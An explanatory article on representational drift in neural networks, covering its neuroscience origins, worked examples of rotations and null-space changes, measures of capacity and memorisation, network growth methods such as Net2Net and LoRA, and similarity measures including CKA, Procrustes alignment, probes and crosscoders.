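# How neural network representations drift during training, and how drift differs from growth in capacity

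## What is a representation, and what does it mean for one to drift?

Representational drift is a gradual change in the internal activity a neural network uses to encode a task, while its performance on that task stays the same. The term comes from neuroscience, where recordings over weeks showed neurons changing their responses in animals whose behaviour had settled. Artificial neural networks show a similar change when training continues after performance has levelled off. Their internal activity can end up quite different from what it was, even though the amount they can represent or store has not grown.

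### How a network is built and trained

An artificial neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers. It takes numbers as input, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image or a coded piece of text, and outputs other numbers, such as a score for each possible label or for each word that might come next. It computes the output using layers of simple units. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and another number called a bias, and usually applies a fixed rule to the sum, such as replacing a negative sum with zero. The result is the unit's activation, which passes to the units of the next layer. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers, and the weights and biases together are the network's parameters.

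In *Representational drift as a result of implicit regularization*, Ratzon, Derdikman and Barak trained a small network with a single hidden layer to predict what a simulated agent will see next as it walks down a corridor with textured walls. The network's prediction is ŷ = σ(x·m + b)·n, where x is the current input (what the agent sees, and its velocity), m is the weights into the hidden layer, b is the biases, and n is the weights out of the hidden layer. The function σ sets negative numbers to zero. The hidden layer's activity is σ(x·m + b), which the weights n turn into a prediction.

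Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. In the corridor task, the loss is the average squared difference between the predicted view and the real one. The gradient lists, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Gradient descent moves the parameters in the opposite direction: θ_new = θ_old − η∇L(θ_old), where θ stands for all the parameters, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient, and η for the learning rate, which sets the step size. Computing the gradient over all the data at every step would be slow, so stochastic gradient descent estimates it from a small random batch of examples. Noise in this estimate is one reason the parameters keep moving after the loss has levelled off.

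Large language models first go through a long stage called pretraining, in which they learn to predict text from a huge and varied collection before developers adapt them to particular uses. During this stage, developers save checkpoints, which are copies of all the parameters at one moment. Checkpoints make drift easy to study in these models because a researcher can give an early one and a late one the same sentence and compare the representations they produce.

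The order of the data matters too. Under i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) sampling, each training example is drawn independently from the same fixed distribution, like drawing a card, putting it back and reshuffling before the next draw. Training on a year of French text and then a year of German is not i.i.d., because the distribution changes when the language does.

### From representation to drift

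The representation of an input is the pattern of activations it produces in the network's layers. For one layer, that pattern is a list of numbers, or a point in a space with one axis per unit. A task with thousands of inputs therefore gives a cloud of thousands of points. The readout is whatever maps these activations to an output. It is often the later part of the network, but it can also be a probe, a small separate model that a researcher trains to predict a label from the activations.

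Neuroscientists use "representation" in nearly the same way. Rule, O'Leary and Harvey (2019), in *Causes and consequences of representational drift*, treated representations as neural activity that correlates with stimuli, actions and cognitive variables. Driscoll, Duncker and Harvey (2022), in *Representational drift*, pointed out that the word suggests an inner map of the outside world, when the activity may only be a step in producing an action, such as turning right. They also had doubts about "drift", because physicists distinguish drift, which is directed motion, from diffusion, which has no direction, and nobody had shown that the changes in neural activity were directed. Defining a representation as only a pattern of activations avoids the first problem. The second is harder to avoid because the term "drift" is already established.

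*Learning continually with representational drift* (van der Veldt, van de Ven and colleagues, 2025) gives the definition that best fits artificial networks. It defines a task as a group of inputs about which a system has to make decisions, such as a collection of images to classify. Drift is a change in the representation of a task without a change in performance on it, and the change has to accumulate. In symbols, if h is the activity of some layer, drift is a nonzero Δh between two points in time while the inputs x and the outputs y stay the same.

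This definition excludes several kinds of change. When a classifier's accuracy climbs from 70 to 90 percent, its activations change a lot, but van der Veldt and colleagues count that as learning rather than drift. They also exclude catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task ruins performance on an old one, even though the activations for the old task change a lot. Nor do they count fluctuations that average out, such as when a neuron becomes more excitable while the animal is alert and then returns to its usual level. Two snapshots are not enough to distinguish such a fluctuation from the start of a lasting change, so they recommend long recordings with as many measurement points as possible.

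Their verbal definition of drift differs slightly from their formula, because it requires only that the overall score stay the same, while holding y fixed requires every answer to stay the same. A classifier could stay at 90 percent accuracy for months while the set of images it gets wrong gradually changed. Its representation may be drifting by the verbal definition, but not by the formula. The verbal definition is more practical, but it relies on the overall score, and a flat accuracy curve is weaker evidence of stable behaviour than it looks.

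The older definition of drift in neuroscience requires fixed experimental conditions, while van der Veldt and colleagues require fixed performance. Their definition has the advantage of covering a network that is learning something new. The network's representation of task A can drift while it learns task B, as long as its performance on A does not drop.

Many authors use "drift" more loosely, for any change in a representation. *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* (2026) describes networks that learned a series of tasks. After each task, the experimenters presented the same held-out inputs and measured how far the representation had moved. They tested several training methods, including naive sequential training, which does nothing to protect earlier tasks and usually leads to forgetting. If performance falls as the representation changes, the change is drift only in the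 loose sense. With replay, which mixes examples from old tasks into the new training, the networks retained their earlier tasks while the representation of the first one kept changing, which is drift in the strict sense. "Representational change" is a safer term for both kinds of change.

### What moves and what stays put

This example uses a hidden layer with two units and leaves out the rule about negative numbers. One input produces the activations (3, 1). The readout multiplies them by the weights (2, 1) and adds the results, so the output is 2×3 + 1×1 = 7.

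Now suppose that further training rotates both the activations and the readout weights by 90 degrees. The activations become (−1, 3) and the readout weights (−1, 2). The output is (−1)×(−1) + 2×3 = 7, the same as before, although both units now respond differently. The old readout applied to the new activations gives 2×(−1) + 1×3 = 1. Anyone who had fitted a probe to the earlier network would wrongly conclude that the information was lost, although it is only encoded in a different direction.

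Suppose a second input gave activations of (1, 2) and an output of 4 before the rotation. Its activations are now (−2, 1), and the new readout still gives 4. The activations for the two inputs are √5, or about 2.2, apart both before and after the rotation. Rotations preserve every distance and angle, so the geometry of the population, meaning the arrangement of the points relative to one another, stays the same. *Summary statistics of learning link changing neural representations to behavior* (2025) makes the general point that standard measures of similarity between inputs do not change when a layer's code rotates, so the tuning of single neurons can reorganise completely with no effect on behaviour.

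Some changes in activations don't require the readout to adjust. If the first input's activations move from (3, 1) to (2, 3), the original readout (2, 1) still gives 4 + 3 = 7. The change, (−1, 2), adds nothing to the output because 2×(−1) + 1×2 = 0. Directions with this property make up the null space of the readout. Rule and colleagues illustrated the idea with two neural signals whose sum carries the information, so the difference between them can change freely as long as the sum stays the same. With two units and one output there is a single null direction. With a thousand units there are 999, so most of a random change in a large population doesn't affect the output. The distances between activations can still change, however. If the second input also moves, from (1, 2) to (2, 0), its output is still 4, but the distance between the two points has grown from about 2.2 to 3.

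So four things can change more or less independently: the weights, the responses of individual units, the geometry of the population, and the readout.

| What happens | Weights into the layer | Units' responses | Geometry | Readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations and readout rotate together | change | change | same | changes |
| Activations move within the null space | change | change | can change | same |
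| A weight changes on an input that is always zero | change | same | same | same |
| Only the output weights get more training | same | same | same | changes |

*Representational drift without synaptic plasticity* describes a model of the brain in which neurons' responses drift only because the neurons become more or less excitable. The connections between them keep their strengths. The closest equivalent in an artificial network is a change in the biases.

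The same work lists the ways neuroscientists have measured drift: falling similarity between a cell's responses on different days, shifts in the stimulus a neuron prefers, neurons dropping in and out of the active population, and falling accuracy of a decoder (the neuroscientist's probe) fitted on one day and not refitted. These do not all measure the same thing. For example, motion within the null space can change single neurons' preferences without reducing the accuracy of a decoder that matches the readout.

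### Where the term comes from

*Dynamic reorganization of neuronal activity patterns in parietal cortex* (Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment that later researchers keep returning to. Mice learned to run through a T-shaped maze in virtual reality, where white or black walls at the start signaled whether to turn left or right at the end. The mice became experts and stayed that way. For a month, the experimenters tracked individual neurons in the posterior parietal cortex, a region involved in turning what the animal sees into movement. On a given day, about 29 percent of the active neurons carried information about which kind of trial was under way. Only about 2 percent of such neurons did so on every day that the experimenters could identify them.

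The population looked much the same from day to day. Similar numbers of cells were active at each point in the maze, and a new decoder trained each day did about equally well. A decoder trained on one day and then left unchanged got steadily worse on later days, though it stayed above chance. Based on the two-unit example, we would expect this if most, but not all, of the change lay in the null space. The neurons fit this picture, since many gained or lost a preference for one kind of trial but fewer than 5 percent switched from one preference to the other. The task also appeared to depend on the region. When the experimenters silenced it, performance fell from about 85 percent correct to just above chance, although they allowed that the silencing may have spread to neighbouring areas.

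Two years later, Rule, O'Leary and Harvey defined "representational drift" as ongoing change in representations without obvious change in behaviour. Researchers have since observed both halves of the worked example in mice. In *The representation of context in mouse hippocampus is preserved despite neural drift*, Keinath, Mosser and Brandon (2022) tracked activity in the hippocampus, which is central to memory and navigation, for over a month. The activity changed in directions at right angles to the code for the animal's surroundings, so the same readout kept working. *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex* describes earlier findings within single brain regions as consistent with orthogonal transformations, which include rotations.

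Some representations drift very little. Face-selective neurons in monkeys have kept their preferences for months, and most studies of motor areas find little change. Stability can also vary within a single neuron. *Stimulus-dependent representational drift in primary visual cortex* reports cells with stable basic tuning whose responses to natural scenes were less stable.

Some apparent drift might be changes in behaviour that nobody measured finely enough. In *A stable hippocampal code in freely flying bats*, Liberti, Schmid and colleagues (2022) recorded from seven bats that repeatedly flew the same paths, and found that most hippocampal neurons stayed stable over days and weeks. Similarity declined slightly, but it declined about as much in a simulation where the neurons were perfectly stable and only the flight paths varied. *Hippocampal representations drift in stable multisensory environments*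 (2025) tested whether unmeasured behaviour could explain drift in mice, using virtual reality to keep sights and other sensations highly repeatable. Differences in environment or behaviour had no detectable effect on the rate of drift. Unmeasured behaviour is therefore unlikely to explain all of the drift in mice, though it may well inflate some of the reported rates.

Neuroscientists have not agreed on definitions of "representation" and "drift." The Transmitter's *What 'drifting representations' reveal about the brain* describes a meeting of about 100 researchers who could not agree on what either term meant. One of them, David Leopold, objected to calling every departure from perfectly constant responses "drift."

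Artificial networks remove most of the experimental doubts, though not the doubts about terminology. A researcher can present the same input to two checkpoints, record every unit, and be certain which unit is which. The parameters change only during training, so a network that has stopped training does not drift, however long people go on using it.

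## How does drift differ from growth in capacity?

A network's representations can keep changing after its performance has levelled off. Whether this change adds capacity depends on what "capacity" means. Lok (2026), in *What Does Model Growth Really Add?*, found three meanings in neighbouring fields. In papers on enlarging networks, capacity means size, such as the number of parameters. In papers on plasticity, the ability of a network to learn something new from further training, it means the effective rank of the activations, which counts the directions that carry substantial variance. In theoretical work on continual learning, it means the ability to represent a series of tasks.

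Comparing capacity with drift requires distinguishing four quantities: expressive capacity, storage capacity, effective complexity and plasticity. Expressive capacity is the set of functions that an architecture can represent with some setting of its parameters. Storage capacity is the maximum amount of information about data, in bits, that an architecture and training procedure can store. Effective complexity is the complexity of the function that the network computes with its current parameters.

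### What a network could compute and what it does compute

Hu, Chu and colleagues (2021), in *Model Complexity of Deep Learning*, used a quadratic to explain the difference between expressive capacity and effective complexity. The expression f(x) = ax² + bx + c can describe any quadratic curve, but nothing more complicated. With a = 0, b = 1 and c = 1, it becomes the straight line x + 1, which is less complex than the expression allows. They write expressive capacity, the upper limit on effective complexity over all parameter settings, as sup{EMC(h) : h ∈ H}, where H is the set of functions an architecture can represent and EMC(h) is the effective complexity of a function h in that set.

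The same thing happens in a neural network with one input x and two hidden units that replace negative sums with zero. If the activations are max(0, x) and max(0, x − 1), and the output weights are 1 and −2, the output is zero for negative x, rises to 1 at x = 1, and then falls steadily, so its graph has three straight pieces. If the parameters change so that the activations are max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and the output weights are 1 and −1, the output equals x everywhere, so the graph is a single straight line.

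Hu and colleagues list the number of straight pieces as one measure of complexity. By this measure, the network's effective complexity is three at one setting and one at the other. Its expressive capacity is three at both, because each hidden unit can put at most one bend in the graph. Training can move the network from the line to the bent graph or back, so effective complexity can rise or fall, but training cannot produce a fourth piece without another hidden unit.

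Plasticity also depends on the current parameters, but in a different way. Suppose all the inputs lie between 0 and 10, and one of a network's two hidden units computes max(0, x − 100). Its activation is zero on every input, and small changes to its weights leave it at zero, so the gradient for those weights is zero and gradient descent cannot bring the unit back into use. The architecture can still represent functions that need both units, so its expressive capacity is unchanged, but the network has lost plasticity because it can no longer reach those functions by gradient descent on this data.

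### How much a network can store

Storage capacity is harder to determine because it depends on how the network learns as well as on its architecture. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues measured it using compression in *How much do language models memorize?* (2025). A model that has memorised a sequence can predict it well, and a predictable sequence needs fewer bits to write down. However, a model can also predict an ordinary sentence it hasn't memorised, because it has learned English.

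They removed this ambiguity by training models on random sequences. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each token was a random choice from 2,048 possibilities, so it takes 11 bits to specify one. A sequence of 64 tokens therefore carries 704 bits, and one sequence doesn't help to predict another. If the trained model can encode a sequence in 104 bits, it must have stored the other 600.

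Morris and colleagues defined the capacity of a learning algorithm L as Capacity(L) = max_X mem(X, L(X)), where X is the data, L(X) is the model trained on it, and mem is the number of bits about X that the model contains. To estimate this maximum, they trained each model on datasets of different sizes. Models memorised small datasets completely. As the datasets grew, the total number of bits memorised rose and then reached a plateau, and they took the plateau value as the capacity.

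The models, which were transformers (the architecture behind most language models), stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. With 16-bit parameters the average was 3.51 bits, and individual models ranged from 2.86 to 3.94. One model with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, or roughly 3 megabytes. Doubling the precision to 32 bits raised the average only to 3.83, so most of the extra precision did not add storage capacity. The study included models from 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters, but the capacity measurements came from models of about 100,000 to 20 million parameters. The study used the largest models to test a related prediction about how easily an outsider can tell whether a text was in the training data.

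At the same 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could store about 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. This rough estimate is a large extrapolation, since the model has 400 times as many parameters as the biggest one in the capacity runs. Morris and colleagues mention an 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 7 terabytes of text, which is nearly 2,000 times the estimated capacity, and text can't be compressed by anything close to that factor.

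As a network memorises its data, the amount it has stored rises towards the plateau, which is the most it can store and stays the same. The stored amount can also fall, even when the model is no smaller. When Morris and colleagues trained models on increasingly large datasets of real text, memorisation of particular examples eventually declined as the models began to learn reusable patterns.

### Why the measurements disagree

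Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, got a lower figure of 2 bits per parameter. They trained models on invented biographies with details such as each person's birthday, university and employer, then calculated the fewest bits a model would need to recall the facts as accurately as it did. The models reached 2 bits per parameter only after seeing each fact about 1,000 times, and reached 1 bit after 100 times.

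Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, got only about 0.785 bits. They were studying grokking, in which a network fits its training data early and generalises much later. Their capacity tests used two-layer transformers with about 5,500 to 21,000 parameters, and each example had a single random label to memorise. Training included dropout, which switches off random units, and strong weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights. Both tend to hinder memorisation, so they probably explain part of the gap, although Song and Ye did not vary them in the capacity test. They describe their figure as the storage achieved in these runs, not as the architecture's limit.

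*Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) reports a similarly low figure of 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter for models that memorised sequences of very unequal frequency. Like the other studies, it found that storage grows in proportion to the number of parameters. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) treats the 2-bit and 3.6-bit figures as results of complementary methods. It measures how wide a transformer has to be to memorise a dataset perfectly, rather than bits per parameter.

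Experiments that change the training but keep the architecture give the clearest evidence that training affects measured capacity. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) trained all the weights of a 2.2-million-parameter model on random sequences. The model stored 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps, 3.62 after 64,000 and 3.95 after 256,000. Stopping at 16,000 steps would have underestimated its capacity by almost a quarter.

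The rest of the dataset also affects how much a model stores about the useful facts. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed useful facts with seven times as much junk text, at 100 exposures per useful fact, storage of those facts fell by a factor of 20. Putting a special marker in front of the useful text reduced the loss to a factor of 2. The model had the same number of parameters in both cases, but the marker let it use more of them for the useful facts.

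Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) found similar effects in *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?*, where they counted how many training examples a network could fit perfectly. Networks usually fitted far fewer examples than they had parameters. Networks trained with stochastic gradient descent fitted more examples than those trained with gradient descent on the whole dataset, and correct labels were easier to fit than random ones. Their measure is much closer to storage capacity, but they call it "effective model complexity" (EMC), the same name Hu and colleagues use for the complexity of the function a network computes at fixed parameters.

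A figure in bits per parameter describes an architecture together with its data and training procedure. A better procedure can raise the figure without adding parameters. But if the stored amount rises because training went on longer, the network is only getting closer to a limit it already had.

### Adding capacity without changing the function

Expressive capacity grows only when the architecture does. To avoid training every large network from scratch, Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens (2015) found ways in *Net2Net* to enlarge a trained network without changing its function. The simplest is to widen a layer, such as the hidden layer from the earlier example, which has activations (3, 1), readout weights (2, 1) and an output of 7.

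1. Add a third unit with the same incoming weights and bias as the first. It has the same activation as the first unit on every input, so the activations become (3, 1, 3).
2. Halve the first unit's outgoing weight, from 2 to 1, and give the new unit the other half. The readout weights become (1, 1, 1).
3. Compute the output, which is 3 + 1 + 3 = 7, as before.

Without the halving, the readout weights would be (2, 1, 2) and the output would jump to 13. Halving works for every input because a weight w on an activation h contributes wh, and wh = (w/2)h + (w/2)h. With k copies, each copy gets 1/k of the original outgoing weight. *Transferable Graph Metanetworks* (2026) proves that the shares can be unequal as long as they sum to the original weight, so 0.5 and 1.5 would work as well as 1 and 1.

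The wider network can represent everything the narrow one could, and more. In the example with one input, a third hidden unit allows a third bend, so the most complex graph now has four straight pieces instead of three. But duplicating a unit puts two bends in the same place and leaves the graph unchanged, so it raises expressive capacity without changing effective complexity.

The old units' responses haven't changed either, although comparing distances between inputs across the whole layer might suggest they have. The two inputs in the earlier example had activations (3, 1) and (1, 2), which are about 2.2 apart. In the wider layer their activations are (3, 1, 3) and (1, 2, 1), which are exactly 3 apart because the duplicated unit counts twice. Comparing only the original units avoids this problem.

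The network may also fail to use its new capacity. Two identical units with identical outgoing weights receive identical updates, so gradient descent keeps them identical and the network can compute only what it could before. Chen and colleagues therefore recommended adding a little noise to the copies, unless the training method already treats units differently at random. Splitting the outgoing weight unevenly between the copies also helps separate them, because the gradient for a unit's incoming weights depends on its outgoing weight. *SPARKLING* (2026) tested uneven splitting and several other simple remedies, and all ended at a higher loss than the paper's own, more elaborate method.

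Unlu (2026), in *Preservation Is Not Enough for Width Growth*, doubled the width of a language model with 8.5 million parameters and continued training it. One version duplicated the old units, while another placed the old network in half of the new one and left the other half inactive at first. Duplication did better in every 16-step test, and also over 128 steps when training included shuffled data and dropout. Without that randomness, the version with the inactive half did better over 128 steps. These are very short runs on a very small model, but they show that preserving the original network's function does not determine which enlarged network will learn best.

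A network can also grow in depth. Chen and colleagues inserted a layer that initially copies its input. Hu and colleagues used the same idea to show that a deeper network can represent everything a shallower one of the same width can. Adding a layer is even easier in transformers, where each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, so a new layer that outputs zero leaves the total unchanged.

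Another option is to add experts, which are alternative subnetworks within a mixture-of-experts layer. A router sends each token to a few of them. *Beyond Sunk Costs* (2025) reports that copying experts, along with the router's weights for them, barely changed a trained model's outputs at first, while adding layers changed them more. Experts add storage capacity even when most of them are inactive. Allen-Zhu and Li found that ordinary models stored only 1.3 times as much knowledge per parameter as models with 32 experts, which used just 8.8 percent of their parameters at a time.

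### Do adapters add capacity?

An adapter is a small set of new weights that developers train on top of a frozen model. The most common kind is LoRA, which replaces a weight matrix W with W + (a/r)BA. A and B are thin matrices, r is their rank, and a is a scaling constant. B starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect at first. If W has d_in inputs and d_out outputs, the adapter adds r(d_in + d_out) trainable parameters.

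LoRA adds the matrices B and A but no expressive capacity beyond what the architecture already had, because the sum W + (a/r)BA has the same shape as W. A developer can merge the update into W and get a model with the original architecture and different parameter values. LoRA does let a developer store new information while keeping the old weights unchanged.

Tan and colleagues measured how much new information LoRA adapters can store. On their small model, adapters stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per trainable parameter, compared with 3.95 when they trained the whole model. Placement made a large difference. An adapter with about 37,000 parameters stored 3.06 bits per parameter in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, while one of about the same size stored 2.03 in the attention layers, which move information between tokens. A typical rank-16 adapter for a 7-billion-parameter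 model has about 40 million parameters, so at 2 bits each it could hold about 10 megabytes.

The frozen model under the adapter also affects how much information the adapter stores. An adapter on a frozen model with random weights stored only 0.71 bits per parameter, because the model's output scale was too small for confident predictions. Adding one trainable number that multiplied the outputs raised this to 3.23 bits per parameter. That number could hold hardly any information, so nearly all of the increase came from the other trainable parameters storing more.

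Ordinary fine-tuning may use almost none of this storage. Tan and colleagues trained an adapter with 2.2 million parameters to do three-digit addition from 2,000 examples. They compared it with adapters trained on other additions and estimated that it had stored about 193 bits specific to its own examples. At 2 bits per parameter, it could have stored more than 4 million bits.

### What happened to the old representations?

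Widening a network by duplication leaves its old representations intact at the moment of growth, but what happens to them next depends on how training continues. In *Grow, Don't Overwrite*, Adila, Mazzawi and colleagues (2026) duplicated the hidden units in the feed-forward layers of Gemma3-1B, a pretrained language model with about a billion parameters, and halved the outgoing weights, as in the example above. They then froze the original weights and trained only the new ones on tasks such as translation and entailment (judging whether one statement follows from another).

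On both tasks, ordinary fine-tuning reduced the model's accuracy on a commonsense reasoning test almost to zero. The enlarged models kept nearly all of their accuracy and learned the new tasks about as well. Adila and colleagues also compared the trained models' function vectors with those of the original model. Function vectors summarise the activations that matter most when a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, and a similarity of 1 means the vector points in the same direction as in the original model. After training on entailment, the similarity was 0.95 in the enlarged model and 0.28 after ordinary fine-tuning. For translation, the figures were 0.76 and 0.58.

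It is hard to say how much of this stability came from growth, since the enlarged models also had their original weights frozen. In a variant for mathematical reasoning, Adila and colleagues trained some of the original weights along with the new ones. The more layers they enlarged, the more the model's original abilities declined, while the version with all the original weights frozen stayed within 2 percentage points. Freezing therefore probably accounts for much of the stability. But the representations still changed, as the figure of 0.76 shows, because the new units add their outputs to the residual stream, so later layers receive different inputs even if their own weights don't change.

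Lok's experiment went less well. He started with a 12-layer language model of 253 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia text, and added 36 new layers at the end, for a total of 857 million parameters. He multiplied each new layer's output by a number called a gate. All the gates started at zero, so the enlarged model initially gave exactly the same outputs as the original.

Lok measured the added capacity using the Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each parameter changes slightly. Its rank is the number of independent ways small parameter changes can alter the outputs. Growth raised the rank by exactly 36, one for each gate. This is far fewer than the 604 million new parameters, most of which have no effect on the outputs until the gates open. The rank measures only what the network can do near its current parameters, so it isn't the same as expressive capacity.

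Lok then froze the original weights and trained the new layers on a collection of books. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose from about 26 to more than 90 on the Wikipedia text. After further training on computer code, perplexity on the books rose from 28 to 481. The model had forgotten a great deal but had lost none of the capacity Lok measured, since all 36 added directions were still present and independent. Training had largely repurposed them, and the directions used for code were almost at right angles to those used for books.

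All the new layers came after the old ones, and the old weights were frozen, so the first 12 layers must have produced exactly the same activations for the Wikipedia text as before. A probe could still have found the information in those activations, but the new layers had changed how it was read out. A network can therefore forget old behaviour even when its earlier representations stay fixed.

Adila and colleagues avoided forgetting and Lok did not, although both froze the original weights. They added capacity in different places, trained on different amounts and kinds of data, and measured forgetting differently. Neither experiment shows which of these differences explains the contrasting results. Lok also used only one original model, so his result may depend on that model's details.

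Growth can also affect which representations form. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (Kapl, Angelis et al., 2025) compares transformers that gained layers gradually during training with transformers that had their full depth from the start. The grown models made better use of their depth, organised the residual stream differently, and developed blocks of layers whose order could be changed. Because the comparison is between finished models, it doesn't show how far any particular representation moved.

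### Drift and growth side by side

Drift and growth can happen separately or together. In the table below, "capacity" means expressive capacity, and performance on the old task stays the same in every case.

| | No capacity added | Capacity added |
|---|---|---|
| **Old representations drift** | The activations and readout of a two-unit layer rotate together. | A developer widens a network and trains all its weights further, and the old units change their responses. |
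| **Old representations stay the same** | Training has stopped. | A developer duplicates a unit and halves its outgoing weights, before any further training. |

The enlarged translation model from Adila and colleagues comes close to being a case of both drift and added capacity. Its function vectors moved while its accuracy on the commonsense test held up. The architecture stays the same throughout an ordinary pretraining run, so any drift happens without added expressive capacity, however far the representations move.

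## How is representational change measured, and which measurements mislead?

Measures of representational change differ in what they count as a change. In the earlier two-unit example, a pure rotation of the hidden layer moved the activations from (3, 1) to (−1, 3) and the readout weights from (2, 1) to (−1, 2), while the output stayed at 7. Some measures score this as a complete change, and others as no change.

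### Comparing activations and neurons

The simplest measure is the cosine similarity between the activations a and b for the same input at two checkpoints, cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖). It is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. In the example it is 0, because 3×(−1) + 1×3 = 0, even though the output is the same. It ignores length, so it stays at 1 if every activation doubles. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) used it as a first pass that takes little compute, averaging it over grammar test items to find the periods of pretraining when representations changed most. They then examined those checkpoints more closely.

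Another approach is to list the neurons (hidden units) that respond most strongly to something and count how many remain on the list later. Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, did this for 169 Python constructs, such as the for loop. The model, OpenCoder-1.5B, has 147,456 neurons in its feed-forward layers, and Wilam called the 5 percent that responded most to a construct its carriers. A rotation usually reduces the overlap between lists. In the two-unit example, the rotation changes the most active unit for the input from the first to the second. A small change can also push a neuron across the cutoff, and about a third of the turnover Wilam measured came from neurons that narrowly crossed it.

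### Comparing geometry

Three other measures compare the whole cloud of activations. Let X be a table with one row per input and one column per unit, with each column's average subtracted, and let Y be the same table at a later checkpoint. Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA depends only on how similar the inputs are to one another at each checkpoint, which the tables XXᵀ and YYᵀ record. If Y = XR for a rotation R, then YYᵀ = XRRᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ, so CKA is exactly 1. It also ignores the overall scale.

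Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a direction in X and a direction in Y whose values across the inputs correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds further pairs that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The correlations don't change under any invertible linear transformation, including rotations and stretches. But if there are at least as many units as inputs, CCA can find perfect correlations in noise, so researchers often discard the low-variance directions first.

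Procrustes alignment finds the rotation or reflection R that brings the two clouds closest together and measures the remaining distance, min ‖XR − Y‖. This distance is zero if the clouds differ only by a rotation. The method also gives R, so a researcher can undo the rotation, turn (−1, 3) back into (3, 1), and get 7 from the old readout again. With a thousand units, R has almost 500,000 free parameters, so it is safer to fit R on some inputs and measure the distance on others.

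Four inputs with activations (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) are enough to make these measures disagree.

| Change | Cosine similarity | CKA | CCA correlations | Procrustes distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate everything by 90 degrees | 0 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 0 |
| Double the second unit's activations | 1 | 0.86 | 1 and 1 | 1.4 |
| Merge the last two inputs at (0, 0) | 1 for the first two inputs, undefined for the others | 0.97 | 1 and 0 | 1.4 |

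Only the merger destroys information, because afterward no readout of this layer can distinguish the last two inputs. But CKA is higher after the merger than after the harmless stretch, because it gives most weight to high-variance directions. A CKA close to 1 is therefore weak evidence that a network has kept a rare or faint distinction.

### Probes and ablation

A linear probe tests for a particular piece of information. A frozen probe, fitted at one checkpoint and applied unchanged to later ones, tests whether an old readout still works. A probe refitted at each later checkpoint tests whether any linear readout works. If accuracy drops for the frozen probe but not for the refitted one, that is good evidence that the encoding has changed but the information is still present, as in the mouse experiments of Driscoll and colleagues.

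When a refitted probe's accuracy is near the ceiling, it can't show how the representation changed between checkpoints. In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) trained probes to tell whether a Python word was playing its grammatical role or appearing elsewhere, such as in a comment. Median accuracy was 0.653 in a network with random weights, 0.998 at the first saved checkpoint and 0.999 after two trillion tokens. The probes' margin, a continuous measure of how clearly they separate the two cases, did vary, rising from 13.8 to 16.5 and then falling to 14.8. Accuracy was also well above chance with random weights, so a probe can partly succeed even when the network has learned nothing.

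A probe shows that information is available, but the network may not use it. Ablation tests directly whether it does. A researcher sets some activations to zero and measures how much the output or the loss changes. In the two-unit example, removing the first unit before the rotation reduces the output from 7 to 1. After the rotation, removing the same unit reduces it only to 6. Ablating individual units therefore makes a rotation look like a transfer of work from one unit to another.

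Removing thousands of neurons is likely to do some damage no matter which ones are chosen, so Wilam compared the loss after removing a construct's carriers with the loss after removing random sets of the same size. Redundancy can also hide a unit's importance. If a developer duplicates the first unit in the earlier widening example and gives each copy half the outgoing weight, removing one copy reduces the output by 3 instead of 6.

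### How a crosscoder works

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions. A sparse autoencoder is trained to separate these features by learning a large dictionary of directions and rewriting each activation pattern as a sum of only a few of them. But if dictionaries are learned separately for two checkpoints, their entries don't automatically match. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced the crosscoder, which learns one dictionary jointly for several layers or models and can be applied to checkpoints.

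1. Run the same text through every checkpoint and collect the activations x_c from each checkpoint c.
2. Encode them jointly as f = σ(Σ_c E_c x_c + b), where E_c is the encoder for checkpoint c and σ sets negative numbers to zero. The result is a single list of feature strengths, f, for all checkpoints.
3. Reconstruct each checkpoint's activations with its own decoder, x̂_c = D_c f + b_c. Column i of D_c, written d_c,i, is the direction of feature i at checkpoint c.
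4. Train the encoders and decoders to minimise L = Σ_c ‖x_c − x̂_c‖² + λ Σ_i f_i Σ_c ‖d_c,i‖.

The first part of the loss penalises reconstruction errors. The second, weighted by λ, penalises active features, so that the crosscoder reconstructs each input from only a few.

Lindsey and colleagues count a feature as the same if it activates on the same inputs, even if its direction changes. After a pure rotation, an ideal crosscoder would find the same features at both checkpoints, but their decoder directions would be rotated. The cosine between a feature's two decoder directions, d_1,i and d_2,i, would show the rotation. When they compared Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model, nearly all shared features had closely matching directions, but a few thousand had low or negative correlations.

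The usual test of whether a feature belongs to one checkpoint is its relative decoder norm, ‖d_2,i‖ / (‖d_1,i‖ + ‖d_2,i‖). A value near 0 means the feature contributes only to the first checkpoint, a value near 1 means it contributes only to the second, and 0.5 means it contributes equally to both.

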